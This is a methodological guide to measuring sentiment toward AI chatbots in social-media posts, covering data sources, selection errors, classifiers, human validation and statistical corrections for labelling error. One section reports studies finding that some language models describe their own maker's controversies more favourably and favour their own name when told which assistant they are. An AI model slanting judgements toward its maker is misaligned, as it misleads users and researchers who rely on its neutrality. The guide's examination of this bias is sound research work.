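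Eligible researchers should soon get public X data free. In July 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) that X would stop charging them for this data and stop forbidding them to scrape it (collect it automatically from web pages). X has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes. Applying may still be slow. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes unexplained rejections and waits of weeks or months at platforms that already run such schemes.

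Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, is the most open. Anyone can read its live stream of public posts without logging in, and in August 2026 it added a replay of past posts for people with an access token (Bluesky, 2026). Bluesky's *Jetstream* documentation describes filters for account and record type but not for words, so the analyst has to collect every post and search the text afterwards. When someone deletes a post, the stream carries a notice without the deleted text. Indiana University's *BlueSky Archive* has saved the stream since August 2023 and is available on request. Archives of the same week may differ because deleted posts can survive on other services, as Bluesky's terms warn (quoted in ConductAtlas' *Bluesky Terms of Service*, 2026).

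### When collection changes partway through

A switch from one data source to another can look like a change of opinion. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts every week, 400 of them negative, and moderators remove 150 of each week's posts within a month, including 100 of the negative ones. An archive that copies posts within minutes gives a negative share of 40%. An API search a month later returns 850 posts, 300 of them negative, or 35%. If the analyst uses the archive up to April 2023 and the API from May, the negative share falls by about 5 points at the switch, even though opinion hasn't changed.

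Dai and colleagues combined Pushshift with the API. They left out deleted and removed posts throughout, which should eliminate much of the difference between the two sources. A subtler difference may remain between older and newer posts. The vote and comment counts for all posts were updated in January 2026, and if deletions were checked at the same time, posts from December 2022 had three years to be deleted or removed, while posts from November 2025 had only about two months. Checking every post at the same age, say 30 days, would avoid this, but the analyst has to be collecting data when the posts reach that age.

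Events on the platform can interrupt a series too. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) reports that almost 7,000 subreddits went private on 12 June 2023 in protest at the API changes, and that closures continued intermittently that month. Its experiment was running at the time in r/climateskeptics, which stayed open but may still have seen unusual traffic. The end of an archive can also mislead. In one of Xu's Twitter collections, accounts seemed to leave the discussion after a climate strike, but the data may simply have stopped.

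The best check is to run the old and new collection methods on the same weeks and compare the sentiment shares. If the methods don't cover any of the same weeks, the analyst can collect posts from an unrelated forum, such as r/cooking, with the same change of method. If sentiment there also jumps in the week of the switch, that would suggest the new method caused the shift rather than a change in opinion of ChatGPT.

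### Errors in selecting posts

Even with a stable source, the rules for choosing posts can affect one period more than another.

| Problem | Sign in the data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Search terms go out of date | posts about one product dwindle while the forum stays busy | read random posts from each period and count the relevant ones that the search misses |
| Posts name several models | the filter discards a growing share of posts | label the stance toward each model separately and compare the results |
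| Users or moderators delete posts | the share of missing posts differs between periods | calculate how unusual the missing posts would have to be to cancel the result |
| Moderation changes | removals jump on a date with no release | save dated copies of the forum's rules and moderator list |
| Duplicates | posts multiply faster than distinct texts | count each text once and recalculate |
| Bots | a few accounts post similar text day and night | leave out the busiest accounts and recalculate |
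| AI-written posts | style becomes more uniform | compare results with and without posts that a detector flags |

Search terms can go out of date when a product is renamed. For *Exploring Public Perceptions of Generative AI in Libraries*, Li, Mandaloju and Chen (2025) searched X for posts about AI and libraries from November 2022 to November 2024. Their list included "Bard" but not "Gemini", the name Google gave the same chatbot in February 2024. The omission probably did little harm to a study of AI as a whole, because the general term "ai" would have caught some of the missing posts. In a study of Google's chatbot, the same list would make interest appear to collapse in early 2024.

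Adding search terms brings in irrelevant posts, since Gemini is also a star sign and Claude a first name. Li and colleagues had 448,407 posts after removing duplicates, and a language model classified only 215,548 of them as relevant. They then kept only posts written entirely in ASCII (basic English letters and symbols), which roughly halved the collection again. This filter removes posts in other languages, but it also removes English posts that contain an emoji or a curly apostrophe, unless the analyst strips those characters first. Losing the posts with emoji is a problem for a sentiment study because emoji often express sentiment.

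Rahimzadeh and colleagues used a language model instead of a fixed word list to find mentions, and it exactly matched 83% of the 601 that one of the researchers found by hand. That figure covers all three years together, so it doesn't show whether the model missed more mentions in some periods than in others.

The rule of one model per post had a larger effect. Together with the exclusion of link posts, it left 185,181 of the 363,546 posts that named a model. People compared rival products more often over time, so the rule excluded a growing share of the discussion. If dissatisfied users are the most likely to mention a competitor, the later figures will leave out more of them.

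Even more posts were missing because users had deleted them or moderators had removed them, about 181,000 (21%) of the 849,603 that Rahimzadeh and colleagues downloaded. Their text may be gone, but we can estimate how much they could have changed the result. Suppose each period had 1,000 posts, 200 of them now missing, and the negative share of the remaining 800 rose from 40% to 50%, or from 320 posts to 400. To cancel the rise, the missing posts from the first period would have to include 80 more negative ones than those from the second, a gap of 40 percentage points. Such a gap is unlikely if moderators applied the same rules throughout, but possible if they started removing complaints or moving them into a single thread.

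Rules and moderators change often enough for this to matter. Smith and Hill followed 316 subreddits from 2020 to 2022, dividing the time into periods of about a month. The list of moderators changed in 31% of those periods and the rules in 10%. They chose subreddits with a history of disputes over moderation, so a typical forum is probably more stable. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) tracks removals by counting comments whose text has been replaced by a "removed" marker, and compares the counts with public logs of moderators' actions.

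Duplicates are mainly a problem on X. Li and colleagues' final collection of 112,046 posts was 73% reposts and contained only 30,270 distinct texts. Their first round of cleaning had deleted just 147 duplicate rows, presumably because each repost has its own sender and time. Keeping reposts is reasonable for measuring what circulated, but it distorts a measure of what people wrote, because one viral joke can count thousands of times.

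Reddit requires automated accounts to register and carry a label, so those that comply are easy to exclude. Unregistered bots are harder to spot, and ordinary accounts can post AI-written text. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors on replies from X, Bluesky and Reddit. The detectors classified 70–80% of replies correctly, even after the AI text had been tuned to look human.

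That accuracy is too low for deleting posts automatically. If 10% of 1,000 posts are AI-written and a detector classifies 75% of each kind correctly, it flags 75 AI-written posts and 225 human ones. The detectors also relied partly on how hostile and emotional the text was. If a detector is more likely to classify rude posts as human, deleting the posts it flags will raise the share of negative posts. An AI-written complaint may also still express a real customer's opinion, especially in a forum where many people use ChatGPT to write.

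### Fixing the choices in advance

An analyst might reasonably try three window lengths, two sets of forums, either posts or users as the unit of analysis, and posts that name either one model or several. Combining these choices gives 24 versions of the test. If nothing had changed and the versions were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Versions that share most of their posts tend to give similar results, so the real chance is lower but still well above 5%.

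*Pre-registration* means publishing a dated plan before looking at the data. The plan names one main version of the analysis and gives the search terms, exclusions and threshold in full. Pre-registration is less convincing for GPT-5, because anyone writing a plan now has already heard how users reacted. The analyst can instead develop the method on the GPT-4o release and run it unchanged on GPT-5, or register a plan before the next model comes out.

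The other versions are still worth running if the analyst reports them all. Smith and Hill tested whether subreddits changed their rules or moderators when active members left. They had to choose how many posts a week, and for how many weeks, counted as active. Different cut-offs changed whether the association was significant and sometimes reversed its direction, so they concluded that the association was minimal at best. Xu likewise found that narrowing a list of phrases about climate backlash reversed one of the Reddit results.

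A robustness check has to cover the result it is meant to support. Rahimzadeh and colleagues shortened their windows to as little as 60% of the original length and found that the changes in themes still correlated at 0.73 or higher with the originals, but they did not report the same check for sentiment. Correlation also measures only how similar the pattern of changes is, so it would still be perfect if every change had halved in size.

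Alternative versions of the analysis should answer the same question. A 21-day window is a fair alternative to a 28-day one, but the share of users is a different quantity from the share of posts, so its result should be reported separately. If all the fair alternatives put the rise between 6 and 12 points, the claim that it is at least 5 points doesn't depend on the choice among them. If they range from −1 to 12, the analyst needs to find out which choice causes the difference, and why.

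## Labelling the sentiment of each post

Rahimzadeh and colleagues had 185,181 posts to label, far more than a research team can read. A *classifier*, a program that assigns labels, has to do most of that work. There are three main kinds: word lists, models trained on labelled examples, and general-purpose language models that follow a written instruction. These three invented posts all come from people unhappy with ChatGPT, and each is difficult for at least one kind:

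- "Great, ChatGPT ate my thesis notes again. Love that for me."
- "Asked ChatGPT how to appeal a parking fine and it opened with 'What a fantastic question! I'd be so happy to help!' Please make it stop."
- "Switched from ChatGPT to Claude on Sunday. Best decision I've made all year."

### Three kinds of classifier

VADER, released in 2014, is one of the best-known word lists. It contains several thousand words and emoticons that people rated from −4 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). The program looks up each word in a post and adjusts its rating for context. For example, it reverses a word that follows "not", strengthens one in capitals, and gives extra weight to whatever comes after "but". It then adds up the ratings and converts the total, s, to a number between −1 and 1:

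score = s ÷ √(s² + 15)

In the first post, VADER rates "great" 3.1 and "love" 3.2. The total of 6.3 converts to a score of 0.85, which is strongly positive. The calculation doesn't connect those words to the lost notes. The second post also comes out positive, because VADER counts the chatbot's "fantastic" and "happy" as the author's own words, and the third comes out positive because of "best".

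The analyst also has to decide which scores count as neutral. VADER's developers suggest −0.05 to 0.05, but *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) used −0.5 to 0.5 when comparing human- and AI-written text. A post whose only rated word is "good" scores 0.44, so it is positive under the first rule and neutral under the second.

Trained models learn from examples instead. RoBERTa is a *transformer*, a type of neural network that represents each word according to the words around it. Its developers trained it to fill in missing words in a huge amount of text. According to *AI in Mental Health* (2025), a version for Twitter learned from about 124 million tweets posted between 2018 and 2021, and then from a smaller set of tweets labelled for sentiment. It calculates how likely each new post is to be negative, neutral or positive in tone, and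 the analyst normally keeps the most probable label.

Such a model may have learned that "love that for me" usually follows bad news. The quoted reply is harder, since most of the emotional words in that post are cheerful. The model has no input for specifying the target, so it will give the third post the same label whether the analyst is studying ChatGPT or Claude. Its training tweets also end eleven months before ChatGPT's release, so it may miss complaints specific to chatbots, such as calling a new version "lobotomised".

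The rule for turning probabilities into labels can matter as much as the model. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, counted how often news articles and party manifestos appealed to values such as security. Labelling a value as present when its probability exceeded 50% undercounted mentions by 39%. Using the threshold with the best benchmark score overcounted them by 28%. A third rule made the classifier use each label as often as human annotators had. This brought the total to within 1% without lowering the benchmark score, but the totals for individual languages were still wrong.

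A prompted language model can label posts without labelled examples. A language model estimates which words are likely to come next (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*). If the prompt contains a post and asks for one of three labels, the most likely continuation is a label. The prompt can also specify the target of the sentiment and how to treat sarcasm and quotations.

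The most likely continuation isn't always correct, though. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small language models on recognising irony in tweets. They scored between 0.62 and 0.80 on F1, a measure that combines missed and false labels and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Companies may also update hosted models without announcing it, so the classifier could change partway through a series labelled over several months. Rahimzadeh and colleagues avoided this by running a downloadable model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on their own hardware.

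The table shows what each kind of classifier would probably do with the three posts.

| Post | Word list | Trained model for tone | Language model asked about ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost thesis notes | positive | probably negative | negative |
| Quoted reply | positive | could be either | negative, if the prompt covers quotations |
| Switch to Claude | positive | positive | negative or neutral, depending on the prompt |

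### Writing the labelling instruction

The third post is positive in tone but bad news for OpenAI, so the label should record stance toward a named assistant. A post that compares two assistants needs a label for each.

Naming the target in the prompt helps but may not be enough. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) describes how a language model's stance labels are biased by the tone of the text and by the model's own leaning for or against the target.

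Rahimzadeh and colleagues wrote a good instruction for posts that name a single assistant. In paraphrase, it runs:

- Judge the author's stance toward the assistant, using only what the title and text state explicitly.
- Choose positive if the author praises the assistant or reports a good experience with it, and negative if the author criticises it or reports a bad one.
- Choose neutral if the stance is absent or unclear. Announcements, benchmark results, tutorials, shared prompts, questions, jokes and eagerness to try something are all neutral, unless the author also gives a verdict or reports how well the assistant worked.
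- Don't treat marketing language as the author's opinion.
- If the author both praises and criticises the assistant, use the main or current stance. If neither dominates, choose neutral.
- Give a short reason based on the text.

To cover the harder invented posts, the instruction could have the classifier label what a sarcastic author means and ignore the tone of a quoted reply unless the author endorses it. For posts that compare products, the instruction should also specify whether leaving ChatGPT for Claude counts as a stance against ChatGPT.

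The neutral rule has a large effect on the results. Rahimzadeh and colleagues first used a simpler prompt to pick 150 posts, 50 with each label. When three people labelled the same posts, the majority labelled only 26 positive, 42 negative and 82 neutral. Ordinary errors from the simpler prompt probably explain some of the difference.

The rule for which posts count as neutral can also create or hide a shift. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts a month, and 300 of them criticise ChatGPT outright. Another 100 are requests for help, such as "ChatGPT keeps logging me out, any fix?" The next month, a login fault raises the number of help requests to 200, while the total number of posts and the number of criticisms stay the same. If help requests count as neutral, the negative share is 30% in both months. If they count as negative, it rises from 40% to 50%. Either rule is defensible, but the analyst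 has to choose one before seeing the results and apply it to both months.

### Human reference labels

To find out how often a classifier is wrong, people have to label some of the posts. Fang and colleagues recommend drawing this sample from every period and source the study will compare. For the GPT-5 question, that could mean 150 random posts from before the release and 150 from after it in each of r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI, or 600 in all. Drawing extra posts with rare labels makes errors on those labels easier to measure, but the analyst must weight the posts back to their real proportions before estimating shares for the whole forum.

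At least two people, and preferably three, should label each post separately, without seeing the classifier's answer. They should follow the same instruction as the classifier, because otherwise a disagreement might come from different rules rather than from a mistake. *Large Language Models' Accuracy in Emulating Human Experts' Evaluation of Public Sentiments* (2025), for example, gave three human coders and OpenAI's GPT models the same definitions of pro, anti and neutral for labelling posts about heated tobacco.

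The next step is to check whether the people agree with one another. The percentage of posts on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who call nearly everything neutral will agree often by chance. *Krippendorff's alpha* allows for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two annotators each label 55% of posts neutral, 28% negative and 17% positive. If they chose labels at random in those proportions, they would disagree on about 59% of posts. If they disagree on only 15%, alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.59, or about 0.75. By convention, researchers treat 0.8 as reliable and about 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

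Rahimzadeh and colleagues' three annotators reached 0.71, with pairs ranging from 0.67 to 0.77. Given their mix of labels, this means any two annotators disagreed on about one post in six. A classifier can't be expected to match such labels perfectly without a clearer instruction. Fang and colleagues advise setting a realistic target before testing any prompts, so the researcher knows when to stop adjusting them.

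The posts used for that adjustment shouldn't also provide the final error rates. *IssueBench* (2025), a study of bias in AI writing, chose its stance classifier by testing 13 models with 8 prompts each on 500 labelled texts. The top score among those 104 combinations is usually due partly to luck on those texts. An analyst with 600 labelled posts could use 200 to choose the model and prompt, and keep the other 400 for a single final test.

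For that test, overall accuracy isn't enough. *Precision* is the share of posts given a label that were labelled correctly. *Recall* is the share of posts that should have a label that actually receive it. Recall for the negative label is also called sensitivity. Rahimzadeh and colleagues published both measures for their final prompt, and the post counts in the table are calculated from those figures.

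| Label | Posts according to people | Posts according to classifier | Both agree | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 42 | 51 | 40 | 78% | 95% |
| Neutral | 82 | 65 | 61 | 94% | 74% |
| Positive | 26 | 34 | 22 | 65% | 85% |

The classifier's label matched the human label on 123 of the 150 posts, an accuracy of 82%. But it labelled too many posts negative (34%, where people labelled 28%) and too many positive (about a third of its positive labels were wrong). The study's overall figure of 38% negative may therefore be somewhat too high, although this sample doesn't represent the full collection well enough to show by how much.

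The sample is also small. Recall for positive posts was estimated from 26 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 94%. The 150 posts, spread over three years, are too few to usefully check whether the error rates changed.

Other models make the opposite mistake. Human labellers judged that 67.5% of a set of 280 tweets about abortion opposed it, but Kotte's three small models found opposition in only 28% to 44%, mostly because they labelled too many tweets as taking no side. Telling the models to reason step by step, or describing them as neutral labelling tools, didn't reliably fix the problem.

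A model can get the total right and still mislabel many posts. One of Kotte's models labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hate speech, the same share as human labellers did. It missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others, but these errors cancelled out in the total. In a month with a higher or lower share of hateful tweets, they would no longer cancel out.

### Word lists compared with language models

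*Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (DeVito, Vallala and colleagues, 2025) compared several classifiers on 2,443 Reddit comments about generative AI in education. Two of the researchers had labelled the comments, settling disagreements by discussion. In the table, "with examples" means the prompt included sample comments with their correct labels.

| Classifier | Accuracy | F1, positive | F1, negative | F1, neutral |
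|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBlob (word list) | 42% | 46% | 41% | 41% |
| VADER (word list) | 60% | 63% | 67% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74% | 79% | 83% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 87% | 89% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 91% | 92% | 94% | 83% |

The comparison makes word lists look weaker than they are. Only the GPT models could see the post that each comment was answering. The researchers also removed special characters, capitals and common words from the text they gave the other methods, although VADER relies on capitals and exclamation marks, and standard lists of common words include "not". A fairer test would probably narrow the 31-point gap between VADER and the best GPT-4o result but is unlikely to close it, because a word list can't identify sarcasm or the target of a sentiment. The study didn't test a trained model such as RoBERTa.

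Every GPT model had the most trouble with neutral comments. For example, when a student complained of being falsely accused of cheating, others suggested using the revision history in Google Drive as evidence. The models tended to label this helpful advice positive, while the researchers labelled it neutral because it expressed no opinion of AI. Adding examples of such comments to the prompt accounts for much of GPT-4o's improvement. An analyst who has time for only one improvement should therefore add a few difficult neutral posts to the prompt.

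### How often labelling errors change the conclusion

A classifier can agree well with human labellers and still lead to the wrong conclusion. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They took 37 labelling tasks, including stance and ideology, from 21 published social science studies and treated the existing human labels as correct. They had 18 language models label the same texts using at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

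The researchers tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing how common a label was in two groups of texts, such as tweets that did and didn't mention Trump. Comparing posts from before and after a release is the same kind of test. They ran each test with the human labels and again with every set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference where the human labels didn't, showed none where the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

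| Source of labels | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk of a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column applies to hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two apply to hypotheses where they did. The overall risk gives both groups equal weight. Even the best model, GPT-4o, led to a wrong conclusion almost a third of the time. When its labels showed a real difference, the estimated size was off by 41% on average.

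High labelling accuracy gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some models with an F1 of 93% still led to them half the time. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that even a model that is 95% accurate can bias a result if its errors are related to what the researcher is comparing. Agreement among human annotators didn't predict the risk. The risk was greatest for results close to the significance threshold, where error rates approached 70%.

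A dishonest researcher could get a false result by choosing the model and prompt that produce it. At least one of the tested combinations found a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Even with only the seven best models, this happened for 70% of those hypotheses. Some combination also reversed a real difference in 68% of cases. Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one is significant. They recommend pre-registering the model and prompt and reporting the results from every combination tried.

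The study behind the 31% figure counts a conclusion as wrong if the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model labels give 0.06, even though the two estimates may be almost identical. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. On the other hand, the researchers discarded texts on which annotators disagreed, and an ordinary forum has many of those. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) also finds that frontier models still disagree with one another, so the choice of model still matters.

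Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. Discarding the model's labels and analysing only a random sample of human-labelled texts protected best against false differences. With 100 human labels, the rate of false differences was about 10%. Adding uncorrected model labels for the remaining texts raised it to at least 30%. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model.

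Two statistical corrections that use human labels to estimate the model's errors also reduced false differences, in one case to the intended 5%, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using the human labels to choose the best model for each task lowered the risk by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

People may not need a classifier for a single before-and-after comparison. If they label 500 random posts from each side of a release and the negative share rises from 35% to 45%, the difference is 3.2 standard errors from zero, which is clearly significant under the simple formula for independent posts. Labelling 1,000 short posts takes a few days. A weekly series covering three years and several companies would need tens of thousands of labels, which is hard to do without a classifier.

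### Whether a model favours its own maker

Rahimzadeh and colleagues used an OpenAI model to label the sentiment of posts about OpenAI and its competitors. If the model labelled posts about OpenAI too positively, the comparison between companies would be biased.

There is good evidence that some models are lenient toward their makers in conversation. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI described their own maker's controversies more favourably than would otherwise be expected. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (total bias toward the maker), xAI's models scored 0.15, OpenAI's scored 0.04, and gpt-oss-120b, the model that labelled the Reddit posts, scored 0.05. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear bias.

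Finke and Casper also used models to score how favourable each of these discussions was, which is much closer to labelling someone else's opinion of a company than discussing a scandal is. When scoring, no company's models showed a significant bias on stories about their maker. The estimate for OpenAI's models was 0.001 (confidence interval −0.013 to 0.017). This is reassuring, though the models were scoring AI-written answers, which contain less slang and sarcasm than Reddit posts.

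A model seems to favour its own name when it knows which assistant it is. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match positive and negative words with the names of rival assistants. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o favoured its own name in at least 90% of its answers. Through the programming interface that researchers normally use, it did so in 51% to 53%, about what chance would produce. Adding one line telling it that it was ChatGPT brought the preference back, and an instruction to be unbiased barely reduced it. An analyst should therefore check that the labelling software doesn't automatically tell the model which assistant it is.

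Models may also favour their own text. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that AI judges tended to give higher scores to text from their own model family, though one of Anthropic's models did the reverse. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that the size of this bias varies by model and task. Both studies concern judgements of writing quality, so their findings matter here mainly if many users write their posts with the assistant they are discussing and the quality of a post affects its stance label.

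A labelling bias in OpenAI's favour couldn't easily explain the long-term rise in the share of Reddit posts about the company that are labelled negative. A constant bias would lower that share throughout and leave most of the rise intact. But it could distort a comparison of the two companies' negative shares in a given month.

The analyst can check this in two inexpensive ways. One is to have a second company's model label the same posts, as Finke and Casper recommend for politically sensitive work. The other is to swap "ChatGPT" and "Claude" in a few hundred posts, along with any other details that identify the product, and have the same model label them again. If it labels the same complaint negative when it is about Claude but neutral when it is about ChatGPT, it is treating the two companies differently.

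## Correcting for labelling errors that change over time

A classifier's mistakes distort a before-and-after comparison least when they are equally common in both periods. The measured level of sentiment is wrong, but a rise in complaints still appears as a rise. If the mistakes become more common, the measured share of negative posts can rise even if opinion has not changed. Human-labelled posts can correct both the level and the false change, but correcting the change requires labels from each period.

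### From the observed share to the true share

Let p be the true share of negative posts, s the classifier's sensitivity (its recall for negative posts) and f its false-positive rate, the share of all other posts that it wrongly labels negative. Then:

observed negative share = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 posts are negative, s is 95% and f is 10%. The classifier finds 285 of the 300 and wrongly adds 70 of the other 700, so it reports 355 negative posts, or 35.5%. Solving the equation for p reverses the distortion:

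p = (observed − f) ÷ (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and was first used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it step by step and notes that it fails when s equals f. In that case, the classifier flags happy and unhappy posts equally often, so its labels contain no information about p. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to labels from language models.

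Rahimzadeh and colleagues published enough validation figures to try this correction. Their classifier correctly labelled 40 of the 42 negative posts, so s is about 0.95, and wrongly labelled 11 of the other 108 posts as negative, so f is about 0.10. The table applies these rates to the reported negative shares, and the neutral and positive rows use the equivalent rates for those labels.

| Share | Reported | Corrected |
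|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, negative, late 2022 | 27% | 20% |
| OpenAI, negative, late 2025 | 46% | 42% |
| All companies, negative | 38% | 33% |
| All companies, neutral | 42% | 53% |
| All companies, positive | 20% | 14% |

The correction lowers both of OpenAI's figures but increases the rise from 19 points to 22. When s and f stay constant, the observed change equals the true change multiplied by s − f, here 0.85, so constant errors make a real shift look smaller but can't make one appear where there is none.

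Labelling errors that change over time can look like a shift in sentiment. If the true share of negative posts (p) stays at 30% and the share of those posts labelled negative (s) stays at 0.95, but the share of other posts wrongly labelled negative (f) rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the observed negative share rises from 35.5% to 39%. That is a rise of 3.5 percentage points with no change in sentiment. By comparison, the fall in negative posts after GPT-5.1, which looked like a partial recovery, was only 4.3 points.

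For drift to explain all of OpenAI's long rise, with the true share constant at 20%, f would have had to climb from 10% to about 34%, which seems unlikely. A less extreme version is harder to rule out. If f rose from zero to 27%, it would also produce the reported rise with no change in opinion, and its average would be about 13%. The 150 validation posts cover the three years together, and an average of 13% fits them well enough. A couple of hundred human labels from late 2025 would show whether f was anywhere near 27% by then.

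### How uncertain the correction is

Forty-two negative posts don't determine s very precisely, and 108 others don't determine f very precisely either. By a standard 95% interval for proportions, s could be anywhere from 84% to 99% and f from 6% to 17%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, complain that users of the correction often treat such rates as known. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, a description of a system at Pinterest, give an approximate formula that includes the uncertainty. SE stands for standard error:

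SE(p)² ≈ [SE(observed)² + p²·SE(s)² + (1 − p)²·SE(f)²] ÷ (s − f)²

Counting only the uncertainty in s and f, OpenAI's corrected share is 20% for late 2022, give or take 6 points, and 42% for late 2025, give or take 5. The rise is 22 points, give or take only 2, because an error in s or f affects both shares in nearly the same way. This smaller margin holds only if s and f were constant over the period. Estimating them separately at each end, with a validation sample of 150 posts each time, would give a margin of about 7 or 8 points on the rise.

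For small samples, simulation is safer than the formula. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's interval, which relies on a similar approximation, performs poorly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a simulation procedure that could also be applied to Reddit posts. Each of 10,000 rounds resamples the data in clusters (for Reddit, all of one author's posts would form a cluster), redraws both error rates at random according to the size of the validation sample, and applies the correction. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. In a week with few negative posts, the corrected share can fall below zero, as it would here if the classifier labelled 8% of posts negative when f was 10%. The 2026 study sets such values to zero.

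A larger worry is that the researchers chose the 150 posts by a first classifier's labels, 50 of each, which can badly distort s and f. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts, 300 of them negative, and a classifier with an s of 90% and an f of 10% labels 340 posts "negative" and the other 660 something else. Someone who checks 100 posts from each group will estimate, on average, an s of 95% and an f of 18%, because false positives are more common in the checked posts than in the forum.

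The distortion is probably smaller for Rahimzadeh and colleagues. The first classifier labelled one-third of their sample negative, and the final classifier labelled 38% of the whole collection negative. Still, the corrected figures above illustrate the method rather than provide better estimates of opinion on Reddit. Drawing the validation posts at random would fix the problem, as would weighting each one by how common its predicted label is in the collection. Dobi and colleagues draw their validation posts from the same random sample that produces the estimate.

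### Why error rates drift

*From case counts to probability sampling*, which simulates weekly disease surveillance, says the correction is unbiased in large samples "under constant test characteristics". Constant characteristics are often a fair assumption for a laboratory test over a few months, but a much worse one for sentiment labelling on a forum where the jokes, products and complaints keep changing.

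The value of f can change even if the classifier doesn't. The published totals for the 150 posts imply that at least 9 of the 11 false positives were posts that people had labelled neutral, so f depends on what kinds of neutral post a forum contains. Suppose a classifier mislabels 25% of non-negative help requests as negative, but 5% of other non-negative posts. If help requests make up a quarter of all non-negative posts, f is 10%. If an outage raises their share to half, f rises to 15%, which produces the false rise of 3.5 points. Releases often bring outages and confusion, so f is most likely to jump in the weeks that analysts want to compare.

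Slang and sarcasm mainly affect s. A classifier trained on older text may miss the complaint when users write that ChatGPT is "glazing" them, meaning flattering them, or when angry users adopt a running joke such as "best upgrade ever". With 42% of posts truly negative, a fall in s from 95% to 85% would lower the measured negative share by about 4 percentage points. A classifier can also miss complaints that mention new product names. One trained before Gemini was released might label "Gemini is just Bard with a new logo" as neutral. These errors would make a backlash look smaller, while mislabelled help requests would make it look larger, and an analyst can't assume that the two cancel out.

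Unannounced updates to a hosted labelling model are another source of drift. Asking for a fixed version may not prevent them, because a version name doesn't guarantee an unchanged model, as *OLAF* (2025), a framework for annotation in software engineering research, points out. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* says that hardware and numerical precision can also alter a model's answers, even on the setting meant to remove randomness.

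Pinterest's figures suggest how much a change of model could affect measured sentiment. Dobi and colleagues tested how well several models detected content that broke one of the site's policies. Gemini 3.1 Pro's sensitivity was 18 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, and its false-positive rate was 6 points higher. If the two models differed as much in labelling negative sentiment, and 30% of posts were negative, switching from Claude to Gemini halfway through a series would raise the observed negative share by 9.6 points, almost as much as the 10.3-point rise around GPT-5. An update to a single model would normally change the results much less than a switch between companies, but the graph would not show when it happened.

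### Correcting with human labels from the same period

With a random sample of human labels from a period, an analyst can correct that period's share without estimating s and f at all. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) takes the classifier's share over all the posts and subtracts its average error in the human-labelled sample:

corrected share = classifier's share in all posts − (classifier's share in sample − human share in sample)

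Suppose a forum has 20,000 posts in July and another 20,000 in August, and people label 400 random posts from each month.

| | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's negative share, all posts | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| Classifier's negative share, sample | 35.5% | 39.0% |
| Human negative share, sample | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Average error | +5.5 pp | +9.0 pp |
| Corrected share | 31.0% | 31.0% |

The apparent rise disappears. An analyst who had labelled posts only in July and reused July's correction would have reported a rise from 31% to 34.5%.

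The method works because the analyst chooses the posts to label at random. The classifier's average error in a random sample should match its average error over the whole month, apart from chance, whatever causes its mistakes. Even if it often misreads sarcasm, the estimate will still be right on average. Zhang and Martinez (2026) point out in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* that this guarantee comes from the sampling, not from any assumption about how the model errs. The guarantee fails if people label only the posts they find interesting, or if the human labels are wrong.

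*Design-based supervised learning* (DSL) uses the same idea but lets the analyst label some kinds of post more often than others, such as taking extra posts from quiet months. It gives each post an adjusted value:

adjusted value = prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ chance of selection

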